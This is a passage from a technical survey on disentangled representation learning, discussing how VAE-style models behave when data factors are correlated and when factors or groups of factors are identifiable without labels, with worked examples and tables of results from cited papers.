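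A model can match the factors locally but still fail globally, for example by using the same dimension for different factors in different parts of the data. Matthes and colleagues rule this out without requiring full support. They require the set of possible factor values to be connected and free of holes. They also require connected slices, meaning that when any one factor is fixed, it must be possible to move between any two allowed settings of the others without leaving the allowed region.

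### Recombining the codes of two images

Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, turn factorised support into a training procedure. They encode two images, build a new code by taking some parts from one and the remaining parts from the other, and decode it. If each part represents one factor and every combination is possible, the result should be a possible image. Two losses train the encoder towards this goal, in addition to a reconstruction loss:

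- The realism loss uses a separate diffusion model, trained on the same dataset, to make the composite image more probable.
- The consistency loss encodes the composite image again and compares the result with the mixed code. Without it, the model could produce realistic images unrelated to the code.

The rule for mixing depends on the kind of factor. For attributes such as colour and shape, each part of the new code must come from the same position in one of the two original codes, because an object has only one colour. For objects, any selection of parts is allowed, because a scene can contain any objects from either image. The rule has to fit the data. On Shapes3D, the attribute rule gave a DCI score of 0.887 and the object rule only 0.127. The score also depends on which losses are combined. Reconstruction alone scored 0.175, adding realism raised this to 0.224, and adding consistency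 instead raised it to 0.597.

Jung and colleagues repeated the Shapes3D experiment with correlated pairs of factors, using the formula from HFS with σ = 0.1. The DCI score was 0.837 without correlation and 0.798, 0.806 and 0.801 with one, two and three correlated pairs. In the HFS experiments, three correlated pairs reduced the score of β-VAE with HFS by almost half. The results are not directly comparable, because the newer method has a diffusion decoder and represents each factor by a group of dimensions instead of a single number. It does not require these groups to be independent.

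They explain the stable scores by saying that their objective does not penalise correlations. This is not quite true of the realism loss, which favours probable images over possible but unlikely ones. With the coins, mixing two copying codes produces disagreeing pairs half the time, and each of these pairs has a probability of 5%. The average log-probability of the composites is −2.74 bits, compared with −1.47 bits for the independent code, which records whether the coins agree. A perfect model of the data would therefore favour the independent code. In practice, the diffusion model may overestimate the probability of rare combinations. The method has no theoretical guarantee, and its users must know in advance which kind of factor they are looking for.

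### Two kinds of dependence

The definitions lead to different conclusions depending on whether a combination of values is rare or impossible. Two sets of points show the difference. In both, x and y range from −1 to 1, and each observation is the pair (x, y), so x and y determine different observed numbers.

In the first set, x and y have the same sign in 90% of the points, and the points are otherwise evenly spread. This is a continuous version of the two coins. The second set is the simplified butterfly, which contains only points where |y| is at most |x|.

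| Property | Mostly equal signs | Butterfly |
|---|---|---|
| Total correlation | 0.37 nats | 0.31 nats |
| Full support | Yes | No: x = 0 never occurs with y = 1 |
| Distance from factorised support | 0 | 0.71 |
| Connected interior | Yes | No: two separate wings |
| Connected slices, x fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Connected slices, y fixed | Yes | No: one piece in each wing |

The first set has the stronger dependence but satisfies every condition. Functional orthogonality and Type D both allow x and y to be recovered separately. But the points fill a square with sides parallel to the axes, so the only linear combinations of the coordinates that could be independent are x and y themselves, and these are dependent. Group-wise independence would therefore place x and y in one group, giving up a separation that the data support.

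The butterfly does not have full support, so the theorem of Simon and colleagues does not apply to it. No other code can satisfy both of the theorem's assumptions for one of the wings, because an orthogonal code that fills a rectangle would give the wing four right-angled corners, and each wing is a triangle. The Hausdorff penalty favours the wrong code. It is positive for a code that copies x and y, but zero for the independent code that stores x and y/|x|.

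The conditions for a global match under Type D also fail. Matthes and colleagues exclude the boundary of a region, and the two wings touch only at a boundary point, so the region consists of two separate pieces. If y is fixed at 0.5, x can lie between −1 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, but cannot move from one range to the other. A model's first dimension could therefore store x in the right wing and y in the left wing. The code would separate the factors perfectly within each wing, but neither dimension would represent the same factor in both.

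The right wing alone, by contrast, is a single triangle with connected slices, so by the theorems on Type D, x and y can be recovered even though they are dependent and many combinations are missing. Dependence and missing combinations are therefore not enough to make grouping necessary. But x and y can be separated here only because they change different observed numbers. If the data were images of a round dot, moving the dot sideways and moving it up would change many of the same pixels, so Type D would put x and y in one group for both sets of points, whatever their distribution.

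Grouping is best justified when some combinations of factors are impossible and the factors also act on the same parts of the data. In images of a dot that stays inside the butterfly, the allowed range of y depends on x, so setting x and y separately can produce positions that never occur. This example supports Li and colleagues' case for grouping. Their example of gender and background warmth in CelebA is weaker, because the unusual combinations are probably rare rather than impossible.

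A finite dataset may not show whether a missing combination of factor values is rare or impossible. With σ = 0.1, Roth and colleagues' formula gives every combination a positive probability. But the lowest value of one factor occurs with the highest value of the other about 2 × 10⁻²² times as often as with the lowest, so in practice no training set contains this combination. Simon and colleagues say that full support should describe what can happen in the world, not what a particular dataset contains. For example, temperature falls with altitude, but a heated room on a mountain is possible. A model trained only on outdoor measurements cannot learn this, so someone has to add such examples or specify that the combination can occur.

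## What models learn when the factors in the data are correlated

Many factors in real datasets depend strongly on each other. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, calculated the correlation between each pair of 39 attributes across all the photographs in CelebA. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and independent attributes have a correlation of 0.

| Attributes | Correlation |
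|---|---|
| Heavy makeup and lipstick | 0.80 |
| Male and lipstick | −0.79 |
| Smiling and high cheekbones | 0.68 |
| Male and heavy makeup | −0.67 |
| Double chin and chubby | 0.53 |
| Young and lipstick | 0.25 |

Park and He also sorted the attributes into seven clusters, but the clusters are not independent of one another. Their method puts positively correlated attributes close together and negatively correlated ones far apart, so "male" and "lipstick" fall into different clusters even though each is strong evidence against the other. Independent groups would have to keep these two attributes together, and other correlations could add most of the 30 attributes in the two largest clusters to the same group.

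Foot length and body height, the example Träuble and colleagues use, are strongly correlated. *Forensic stature estimation* (García-Mora, Regife-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven studies of footprints and height, most of which found correlations between about 0.6 and 0.88. The correlation was often higher when studies pooled men and women, as expected if sex affects both measurements, but it remained strong within each sex. *Sexual dimorphism in Homo erectus inferred from 1.5 Ma footprints near Ileret* includes a US Army sample in which foot length accounts for 71% of the variance in height, a correlation of 0.84.

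If height and foot length are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of r, their total correlation is −½ ln(1 − r²). For r = 0.85, this is 0.64 nats, about twice the dependence between x and y in the simplified butterfly.

### Why an independent prior favours mixed codes

The earlier result that a fixed, independent prior can fit dependent factors only with a mixed code is Proposition 1 of Träuble and colleagues. Its proof compares the true distribution of the factors, p\*(c), with the distribution that the model implies. If a smooth, invertible map f turns the factors c into a code z = f(c), the implied distribution is

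p_θ(c) = p(f(c)) × |det ∂f/∂c|

where p is the prior and the determinant corrects for stretching. The argument has four steps:

1. If each image determines its factors, the model's average log-likelihood falls short of the optimum by KL( p\*(c) ‖ p_θ(c) ). It reaches the optimum only if the two distributions are equal.
2. In a disentangled code, each latent dimension depends on one factor. The determinant is then a product with one term per factor. The prior is also a product, so p_θ(c) must be one too.
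3. The true factors are dependent, so p\*(c) is not a product. The two distributions differ, and the shortfall is greater than zero.
4. A code that mixes the factors can avoid this shortfall, because some mixtures of dependent factors are independent of each other.

As with the coins, the smallest shortfall for a disentangled code is the total correlation of the true factors, which is 0.64 nats per image for height and foot length. Let h and l be the two measurements, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The code

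z₁ = (h + l)/√(2(1 + r)),  z₂ = (h − l)/√(2(1 − r))

has no shortfall, since its dimensions are independent standard Gaussians. The first represents overall size and the second represents proportions.

The same reasoning extends to groups of factors. If hair colour is independent of height and foot length, a model can mix height and foot length in two dimensions, keep hair colour in a third and still reach the optimum. It could also reach the optimum by mixing all three, so the proposition does not guarantee that the mixing stays within the dependent pair.

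The proposition also does not establish that training will produce a mixed code. A shortfall of 0.64 nats is small compared with the 7 nats of reconstruction that β-VAE lost on dSprites when β rose from 1 to 2, so other features of the model could outweigh it. The result applies only to a fixed, independent prior, and Simon and colleagues prove that other constraints can recover dependent factors.

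### Training on one correlated pair

Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models without labels, using six types of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six settings and five random seeds for each. Every model had ten latent dimensions. In each dataset, one pair of factors was correlated and the others were independent. They trained a further 1,380 models on paired images.

Träuble and colleagues correlated the pair using the formula that Roth and colleagues later adopted, with σ set to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7, and also left the pair uncorrelated for comparison. These values of σ give linear correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, so the strongest is comparable to the correlation between height and foot length. At σ = 0.2, for every million times the lowest value of one factor occurs with the lowest value of the other, it occurs about four times with the highest. At σ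 = 0.7, it occurs with the highest value 36% as often as with the lowest.

The study measures mixing with a pairwise entanglement score. Decision trees predict each factor from the code, and each latent dimension gets a weight for its contribution to that prediction. A factor and a dimension count as linked if the weight exceeds a threshold. The score for two factors is the highest threshold at which shared dimensions still connect them, so it is high when the same dimension matters for both.

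In each cell below, the first number is the average score for the correlated pair and the second is the median score for the other pairs.

| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| Shapes3D, object colour and size | 0.29 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 | – | – |
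| Shapes3D, object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.09 | – | – |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

Strong correlation clearly causes models to mix factors on Shapes3D, but the effect nearly disappears at σ = 0.7. The effect is much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, where models mix factors to some extent even without correlation.

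The methods that put extra weight on total correlation mixed the correlated pair most. For object size and viewing angle at σ = 0.2, the average score was 0.48 for FactorVAE and 0.41 for β-TCVAE, compared with 0.38 for β-VAE. Without correlation, the order was reversed, with FactorVAE at 0.03, β-TCVAE at 0.05 and β-VAE at 0.08. This fits Proposition 1, since a stronger push towards independent dimensions helps separate independent factors but mixes correlated ones more. Each average covers only 30 models.

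Standard scores largely failed to show that models had mixed the correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend with correlation strength when they computed MIG, DCI and similar scores over all factors, but DCI did reveal the mixing when they restricted it to the two correlated factors. Averaging over all factors may also explain why, in the experiments of Roth and colleagues, one correlated pair left β-VAE's score on Shapes3D almost unchanged, while three pairs cut it by nearly half.

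Jung and colleagues found that the DCI score stayed near 0.80 even with three correlated pairs. Averaging is less of a concern here, because three pairs can involve all six factors of Shapes3D. But they trained only three models per setting, and without correlation the scores had a standard deviation of 0.105, so a moderate decline is still possible.

Dependent factors also make disentanglement harder to measure. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) point out that a dimension that records only the shape of a fruit still carries information about its colour, because most banana-shaped fruits are yellow. They therefore ask what a dimension reveals about other factors once its own factor is known.

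This test gives the expected answer for the coins that agree in 90% of tosses. Once coin 2 is known, a dimension that copies it adds no information about coin 1, while a dimension that records whether the coins agree adds 0.47 bits. A code that copies each coin into its own dimension should also do well on the entanglement score, because an accurate predictor of one coin doesn't need the dimension that copies the other.

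### Two mixed dimensions among separate ones

Träuble and colleagues examined the model with the highest DCI score among the 180 trained on Shapes3D with object size and viewing angle correlated at σ = 0.2. Two of its dimensions each encoded both factors. One followed the main line of the correlation, so that size and angle rose together. The other changed them in opposite directions, over the narrow range found in the training data. These axes correspond to overall size and proportions in the example of height and foot length. Principal component analysis would choose the same axes, which fits the tendency of VAEs to learn orthogonal directions.

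Even so, the model could reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that were effectively absent from training. In a plot of the two mixed dimensions, the codes for images of equal size lay along slanted lines, and so did the codes for images of equal angle. The codes for the unseen combinations fell where these lines would cross if extended. Together, the two dimensions encoded both factors, although neither represented one factor alone. Four other models, trained with object colour as one of the correlated factors, gave similar plots.

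A model trained for full independence can thus end up partially disentangled, with the correlated pair sharing two dimensions and the other factors largely separate. The low scores for the other pairs on Shapes3D support this reading, but each score is a median, which can hide a few badly mixed pairs. Träuble and colleagues also report that in some models no two dimensions alone encoded the correlated pair. They mainly studied linear correlations between two factors, so their results do not show whether three or four dependent factors would share dimensions in the same way.

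The sum and difference of two factors correlated in this way are almost independent, so a search for statistically dependent dimensions in the trained code would probably not group the two mixed dimensions together. Finding that they belong together requires comparing them with the true factors.

### Repair with labels or paired images

Since the two dimensions still contain both factors, a few labels can separate the factors. Träuble and colleagues used labelled images to find the two dimensions, fitted a linear regression from them to the true factors, and replaced the dimensions with the regression's predictions. For object size and viewing angle, 100 labelled images lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. At σ = 0.2, where the correlation is stronger, even 10,000 labels lowered the score only to 0.15.

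Linear regression is unsuitable for colours because they have no natural order. A small neural network with 1,000 labels lowered the score for object colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but it lowered the score for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. The method also fails when the mixing extends beyond two dimensions.

Paired images worked better and needed no labels. The two images in a pair differed in one unidentified factor. The model estimated which latent dimensions had stayed the same and averaged the encoder's output for them across the pair. Of these models, 360 were trained only on pairs that preserved the correlation, so a change in one of the correlated factors was usually small. They often reached a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength. The other 1,020 models, trained on pairs that sometimes broke the correlation, did similarly well.

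Training on paired images also reduced unfairness, which Träuble and colleagues measured by treating one correlated factor as protected and testing how much predictions of the other depended on it. This dependence grew with the correlation in unsupervised models. It was far lower, and sometimes zero, in models trained on paired images, which suggests that much of the unfairness came from mixing the two factors in the code.

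Labels do not help if the training objective still requires the latent dimensions to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol et al., 2021) demonstrates this with two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8. The paper trains a linear model on noisy measurements of both factors, using their true values as labels, to predict each factor from its own latent dimension. The table shows the share of the factors' variance that each version of the model explained.

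| Requirement | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction and independent dimensions | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction and conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The second version makes the dimensions independent by subtracting 0.46 times the measurement of one factor from 1.07 times that of the other. The third version requires independence only among cases with the same value of a factor. For example, the dimensions for height and foot length may be related across the whole population, but among people of the same height, the height dimension must not help predict the foot length dimension. The third version recovered the true factors, and its accuracy did not change when the correlation disappeared.

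### Correlations hidden within a factor

Conditional independence can fail when one value of a factor covers several distinct patterns. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of motion sensors that record people's activities. "Walking" includes strolling and brisk walking, and different people may favour one or the other.

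Suppose two people walk equally often, but one strolls on 75% of walks and the other on 25%. Whether someone is walking then gives no information about who it is, but the style of walking gives 0.19 bits. If the model records the style in the dimensions for activity, they cannot be independent of the dimensions for identity, even among walks. A penalty on this dependence favors models that discard the style, although the style helps to distinguish a brisk walk from a run.

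This case matters for group-wise independence because activity and identity each have several latent dimensions, and these two groups of dimensions may be dependent even if the labels are independent.

Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, needs labels for the attributes but not for the patterns within them. It finds the patterns by clustering the codes for each activity, and requires independence only within each cluster. As in FactorVAE, a discriminator compares genuine codes with shuffled ones, but CoDID shuffles only within a cluster. If a cluster accidentally combines strolling and brisk walking, shuffling produces them in the wrong proportions for each person. CoDID learns weights that correct these proportions, and uses the same weights to determine how to split the cluster.

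The experiments cover seven datasets. In the first three in the table, the test data had the opposite correlations to the training data. In the other four, the test data came from new people or new operating conditions. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, in per cent. "Labels only" means ordinary supervised training.

| Dataset | Labels only | Independence | Conditional independence | Factorised support | CoDID |
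|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 79.2 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
| Coloured clothing | 77.8 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 66.2 | 84.1 |
| Dogs and backgrounds | 55.6 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 46.8 | 68.3 |
| Activity, UCI-HAR | 71.2 | 74.9 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 86.2 |
| Activity, RealWorld | 64.6 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 48.9 | 70.9 |
| Activity, HHAR | 80.8 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 88.4 |
| Machine faults | 72.7 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 90.7 |

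Requiring independence reduced accuracy by more than 15 points on the digit and clothing data, where Hu and Chen had built in strong hidden correlations, but helped slightly on the sensor data. Factorised support did worse than ordinary training on six of the seven datasets. CoDID had the highest accuracy on all seven and beat the best alternative by 7.8 points on average.

The clustering can also do harm. When Hu and Chen repeated ordinary clustering during training, accuracy on the digits was 76.5%, compared with 79.0% when they clustered once and kept the result. They attribute this to a cycle in which poor clusters lead to poor codes, which lead to worse clusters.

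### The price of uncorrelated dimensions

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, calculate how much alignment a model loses when its latent dimensions must be uncorrelated. They assign one dimension to each covariate, an observed property such as a patient's cancer subtype. A linear transformation of the code then maximises the correlation between each dimension and its covariate, subject to one of several constraints.

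Suppose two covariates have a correlation of 0.8 and the code contains both without error. The three main constraints give the following results:

| Constraint | Correlation with own covariate | Correlation with other covariate | Correlation between dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uncorrelated dimensions | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| No correlation with the other covariate | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |

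Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that the total alignment always follows this order, with ties in special cases, and that intermediate solutions connect the first two rows. The solution in the last row removes from each dimension everything that the other covariate can predict. This weakens the alignment and leaves the dimensions strongly correlated with each other, which is surprising because this solution might seem the cleanest form of separation.

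The calculation also supports requiring independence between groups rather than full independence. If covariates in different groups are uncorrelated, a code that copies every covariate already has uncorrelated groups. Requiring uncorrelated groups therefore does not reduce alignment, whereas requiring uncorrelated dimensions within a group does. However, the theorem concerns linear correlations, so it guarantees independence only for jointly Gaussian codes.

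The trade-off also appeared in simulations with five covariates and 500 observations, repeated 20 times. Łazęcka and Szczurek then applied the transformations to the codes that three pretrained image models produced for 2,000 pictures, with 20 animal categories as the covariates, and found the predicted order again. In gene and protein data from 150 breast cancer patients, the individual dimensions explained the most data when their correlations were unconstrained and the least when they had to be uncorrelated.

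In the simulations, DCI disentanglement and completeness rose as the dimensions were allowed to become more correlated. Separated attribute predictability (SAP), which measures how far the best dimension for predicting a covariate outperforms the second best, was instead higher when the dimensions were uncorrelated. MIG, which also compares the best dimension with the second best, differed from DCI in the same way for the two dependent coins.

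## Whether factors or groups can be recovered without labels

Even with unlimited data and perfect training, a model may miss the true factors, because a different set of factors can explain the data equally well. A model is identifiable if any two versions of it that give the data the same distribution p(x) also have the same latent factors, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

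The ordinary VAE fails this test because its Gaussian prior is the same in every direction. Suppose the size and brightness of a square are independent standard Gaussians, u₁ and u₂, and a decoder f turns them into an image. The mixtures from earlier, (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2, have the same joint distribution, so a second decoder can take them as its code, undo the mixing, apply f and generate the same images with the same probabilities. A square with size 1 and brightness 0 has the code (1, 0) in the first model and (0.71, 0.71) in the second, and no number of images can show which code is right. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) points out that a neural network can absorb this mixing in its first layer.

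### Linear mixtures

If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, ICA can recover the factors, except for their order and scale, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, review how non-Gaussian factors rule out rotated solutions. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square evenly, and rotating the square into a diamond makes its coordinates dependent. One Gaussian factor is allowed because a rotation that mixes factors can keep them independent only if they are all Gaussian.

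For groups, Cardoso gave no identifiability result, as Theis notes, and later proofs covered only groups of equal size. The theorem in Theis allows groups of any size. It assumes that:

- the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent groups;
- all variances and covariances are finite;
- every group is irreducible under linear maps;
- no group is Gaussian.

Any two solutions then contain the same groups, up to their order and an invertible linear map inside each. The proof shows that if a linear map extracts an irreducible group from the data and leaves a remainder independent of that group, the group must be one of the true ones.

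The last condition matters only for single dimensions, since a matrix can always split a larger Gaussian group into independent dimensions. A second version of the theorem collects all Gaussian dimensions into one part. The data determine this part as a whole and every non-Gaussian group, but not the directions within the Gaussian part. Jointly Gaussian height and weight lie entirely in the Gaussian part, so the earlier split into height and adjusted weight is one of infinitely many independent splits.

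Theis only sketches the proof, as does *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*. Gutch and Theis returned to the theorem in 2012, and statisticians still use it. *Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (2026), for example, applies it to a family of distributions built from independent groups. The dimensions within each group are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the map inside a group can only be a rotation or reflection.

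### Nonlinear mixtures

Neural network decoders are not linear, and without linearity both guarantees fail. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that a nonlinear map can turn any set of continuous variables into independent standard Gaussians. The construction extends the percentile method that made x and y independent in the butterfly:

1. Replace the first variable with its percentile.
2. Replace the second with its percentile among cases that have the same value of the first.
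3. Replace the third with its percentile among cases that agree on the first two, and continue in this way.
4. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian.

One can construct independent components starting from any variable, and can transform the data in any way beforehand, so there are infinitely many sets of them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that, if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable, such as the brightness of one pixel, could count as an independent component.

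Locatello and colleagues' theorem assumes at least two independent true factors with a joint density. Infinitely many invertible maps then leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one almost everywhere. One such map converts each factor to a Gaussian variable, rotates the resulting vector, and converts each coordinate back to its original distribution.

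Suppose two factors are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and an image has the values (0.9, 0.5). The matching Gaussian values are (1.28, 0). The 45-degree mixture turns these into (0.91, 0.91), and converting back to percentiles gives (0.82, 0.82). If the first true factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, both new factors fall from 0.82 to 0.5. Yet the new factors still fill the square evenly. A linear rotation would be detectable because it turns the square into a diamond, but this map bends the inside of the square and keeps its outline.

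A code that perfectly matches one set of factors therefore completely mixes the factors in another set that explains the data equally well. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement requires both inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) and data that suit them. The theorem does not imply that every model will fail, but in their experiments, random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

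### Why grouping does not help

Requiring independence only between groups leaves the same freedom. Suppose the true groups g₁, …, gₘ are independent, with any dependence inside each group.

1. Apply the percentile construction separately within each group. This map, Tⱼ for group gⱼ, gives independent standard Gaussians. Since the groups were independent of each other, all dimensions are now independent.
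2. Rotate all the dimensions together, so that dimensions from different groups mix.
3. Apply the inverse map Tⱼ⁻¹ to the dimensions in the place of group j.

The rotation does not change the joint distribution of the Gaussians, so step 3 restores the original distribution of the groups. The new groups are independent, with the same dependence inside each one as before. A decoder that first undoes the three steps generates exactly the same data from the new groups, even though they mix the old ones.

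For example, take images of a dot in the right wing of the butterfly, where x lies between 0 and 1 and |y| is at most x. The dot's brightness is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and independent of its location. The percentile of x is x², and the percentile of y for a given x is (1 + y/x)/2. Mixing the Gaussian values for x and brightness as before gives these codes:

| True location | True brightness | New first group | New second group |
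|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.77, 0.39) | 0.60 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.9 | (0.94, 0.47) | 0.26 |
| (0.3, 0.15) | 0.5 | (0.41, 0.21) | 0.17 |

Only the brightness of the dot changes between the first two rows, but both groups of the new code change. Both groups also change between the first and third rows, where only the location changes. Over the whole dataset, the new first group fills the same triangle as the true location and is independent of the new second group.

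No penalty on dependence between groups can distinguish the two codes, because between-group total correlation and HSIC are zero for both. Irreducibility, the key condition in the linear case, does not distinguish them either, because the new groups have the same distribution as the old ones and are therefore just as irreducible. PDisVAE, HFVAE and HSIC-VAE can find the true groups only if something else in the network, training or data favours those groups.

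### Whether a different prior helps

Stühmer and colleagues correctly respond that the impossibility theorem's proof covers only priors in which all latent dimensions are independent, whereas the ISA-VAE prior allows dependence within groups. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote but expect a similar result for other priors.

Khemakhem and colleagues give the argument for the general case. Let T be the percentile construction applied to all the latent dimensions at once, and let M be any rotation. Then

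z′ = T⁻¹( M T(z) )

has the same distribution as z, whatever the prior. The argument for groups is a special case in which T acts on each group separately. A fixed prior of any shape therefore leaves the factors undetermined if the decoder can be any nonlinear function.

The ISA-VAE prior rules out most ordinary rotations within a group, which removes an ambiguity when the decoder is linear. With a neural network decoder, nonlinear versions of these rotations remain possible. The prior may still improve results in practice, because a decoder that has to undo a nonlinear rotation is more complicated and training may be less likely to reach it. If so, the improvement depends on the network's bias toward simpler decoders as well as on the prior.

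### Auxiliary variables

Khemakhem and colleagues restore identifiability by letting the prior depend on an additional observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of a recording. This variable changes the distributions of the factors but does not reveal their values. The factors must be independent of each other given u, and the decoder must be the same for every value of u.

In one example, two independent Gaussian factors have variances u and u². At u = 1 both variances are 1, so a 45-degree rotation that mixes the factors still gives independent dimensions and goes undetected. At u = 2 the variances are 2 and 4, and the mixed dimensions have a correlation of −1/3. A decoder that uses the mixed code for every value of u therefore violates the independence assumption.

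The theorem requires u to take enough values with sufficiently different effects. If u changes both the mean and the variance of n Gaussian factors, 2n + 1 values can be enough. The model then recovers the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. Changing only the means is not enough, because rotated Gaussians are still independent after a shift.

*Nonlinear ISA with Auxiliary Variables for Learning Speech Representations* (Setlur, Poczos and Black, 2020) extends the approach to groups. In speech, one group might describe the speaker and another the sounds spoken, with time as the auxiliary variable. A network learns to distinguish real pairs of an observation and its time from mismatched pairs. It must do this by adding up one score for each group of latent dimensions.

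With unlimited data and a perfectly trained network, each learned group is then an invertible function of exactly one true group. For n groups of d dimensions, the theorem needs 2 × n × d + 1 suitably different values of u, or 13 for two groups of three dimensions. It also assumes that all groups have the same known size. Since real data are limited, Setlur and colleagues add an HSIC penalty on dependence between the groups during training.

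Labels can fail to separate groups, depending on how the data's distribution changes with the label. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, study hidden states of systems such as markets and power grids, and show that round Gaussian groups allow "hidden twists". Suppose one group is a round two-dimensional Gaussian and another is brightness. Rotating the first group by an angle that depends on the brightness leaves its distribution the same at every brightness, so the groups stay independent, but changing the brightness now changes both. If the labels only stretch the Gaussian equally in all directions, it stays round, so they cannot reveal the twist.

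Dadgostari and Nazemi also prove that the data can determine the groups up to order and an invertible map inside each. They assume that the groups are independent with smooth, positive densities, that each labelled change alters the distribution of one group, that the changes are varied enough, and that no group can be split further in a way consistent with the changes. Gaussian groups can satisfy these conditions, but not if the changes only shift two or more of their dimensions separately.

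### Pairs of observations

Pairs of images that share some factors can replace the auxiliary variable. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that the second image keeps the first image's values for a random subset of factors and has newly sampled values for the others. The model is given the number of factors that change, but not which ones. If size changes and brightness does not, the true code changes in one dimension while a rotated code changes in both, so the pairs make the rotation detectable.

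The theorem assumes independent factors and a smooth, invertible decoder. It also assumes that each factor has some chance of being the only one shared within both of two randomly chosen pairs. For example, one pair might share position and size and another position and colour, so that only position is shared within both. Under these conditions, unlimited data determine the factors up to order and rescaling.

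When the condition on shared factors fails, the factors may be recoverable only in groups. Suppose there are four independent factors, and each pair changes either position and size together or colour and brightness together. No combination of pairs isolates position. A code can mix position with size while preserving their joint distribution, and every pair will look the same as before. Position and size can therefore be separated from colour and brightness, but not from each other. Since all four factors are independent, the grouping comes from which ones change together.

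Training on paired images reliably separated the factors in more than 15,000 models across five datasets, even when the model had to estimate how many factors had changed between the two images. The theorem does not cover dependent factors, but experiments by Träuble and colleagues suggest that paired images can also be used to separate them.

### Actions that affect few factors

Sequences of observations provide another source of information if actions affect only some of the factors. In *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022) train a VAE on such sequences while learning a graph, with as few links as possible, of which actions and earlier factors influence each latent dimension.

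Mixing adds links. If an action moves a ball only sideways and two latent dimensions both contain the sideways position, the action affects both. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) expresses the idea with derivatives. Given the past, the factors are independent of each other, so if action a does not affect factor zᵢ,

∂² log p(z | past, a) / ∂a ∂zᵢ = 0

A mixed code usually has fewer zeros of this kind, so its graph is denser.

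The theorem of Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien predicts which factors stay mixed. When the evidence comes only from actions, true factor i does not depend on learned dimension j if some action affects factor i but not factor j. For a ball with a horizontal position x, a vertical position y and a colour, the available actions determine the result:

| Factors affected by each action | Learned code |
|---|---|
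| Push: x and y. Repaint: colour | Colour separate; x and y mixed in two dimensions |
| Also slide: x only | Colour separate; one dimension for x; one that may mix y with x |
| Also lift: y only | One dimension for each factor |

In the first row, the code separates into two groups, as in independent subspace analysis. The groups follow from the actions, so they would be the same if x and y were independent. The second row has no counterpart in group-wise independence, because the mixing goes only one way. A user can read x from one dimension of this code but needs two to work out y. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien call both results "partial disentanglement", which they define to cover any code that removes some but not all of the possible mixing.

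The theorem assumes a smooth, invertible decoder, factors that respond strongly and variably enough to the actions and the past, and a learned graph with no more links than the true one. It also restricts the distribution of each factor, for example to a Gaussian with fixed variance, in which case any remaining mixing is linear.

Simulations with ten factors and 20 observed variables confirmed the predicted pattern on four graphs that do not allow complete separation. The score for this pattern measures how well a linear regression recovers the true factors from only the dimensions the theorem allows. It averaged between 0.70 and 0.83 without the limit on links and almost 1 with it. The score for a one-to-one match stayed clearly lower, as the theorem predicts. However, the models received the true number of links, which is unknown for real data.

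### Restricted decoders

The impossibility proofs rely on the decoder being able to undo any nonlinear map. The orthogonality condition of Simon and colleagues and the mechanistic independence of Matthes and colleagues both limit this ability, and two other papers from 2026 restrict the decoder in different ways. None of the four approaches uses labels, pairs or actions.

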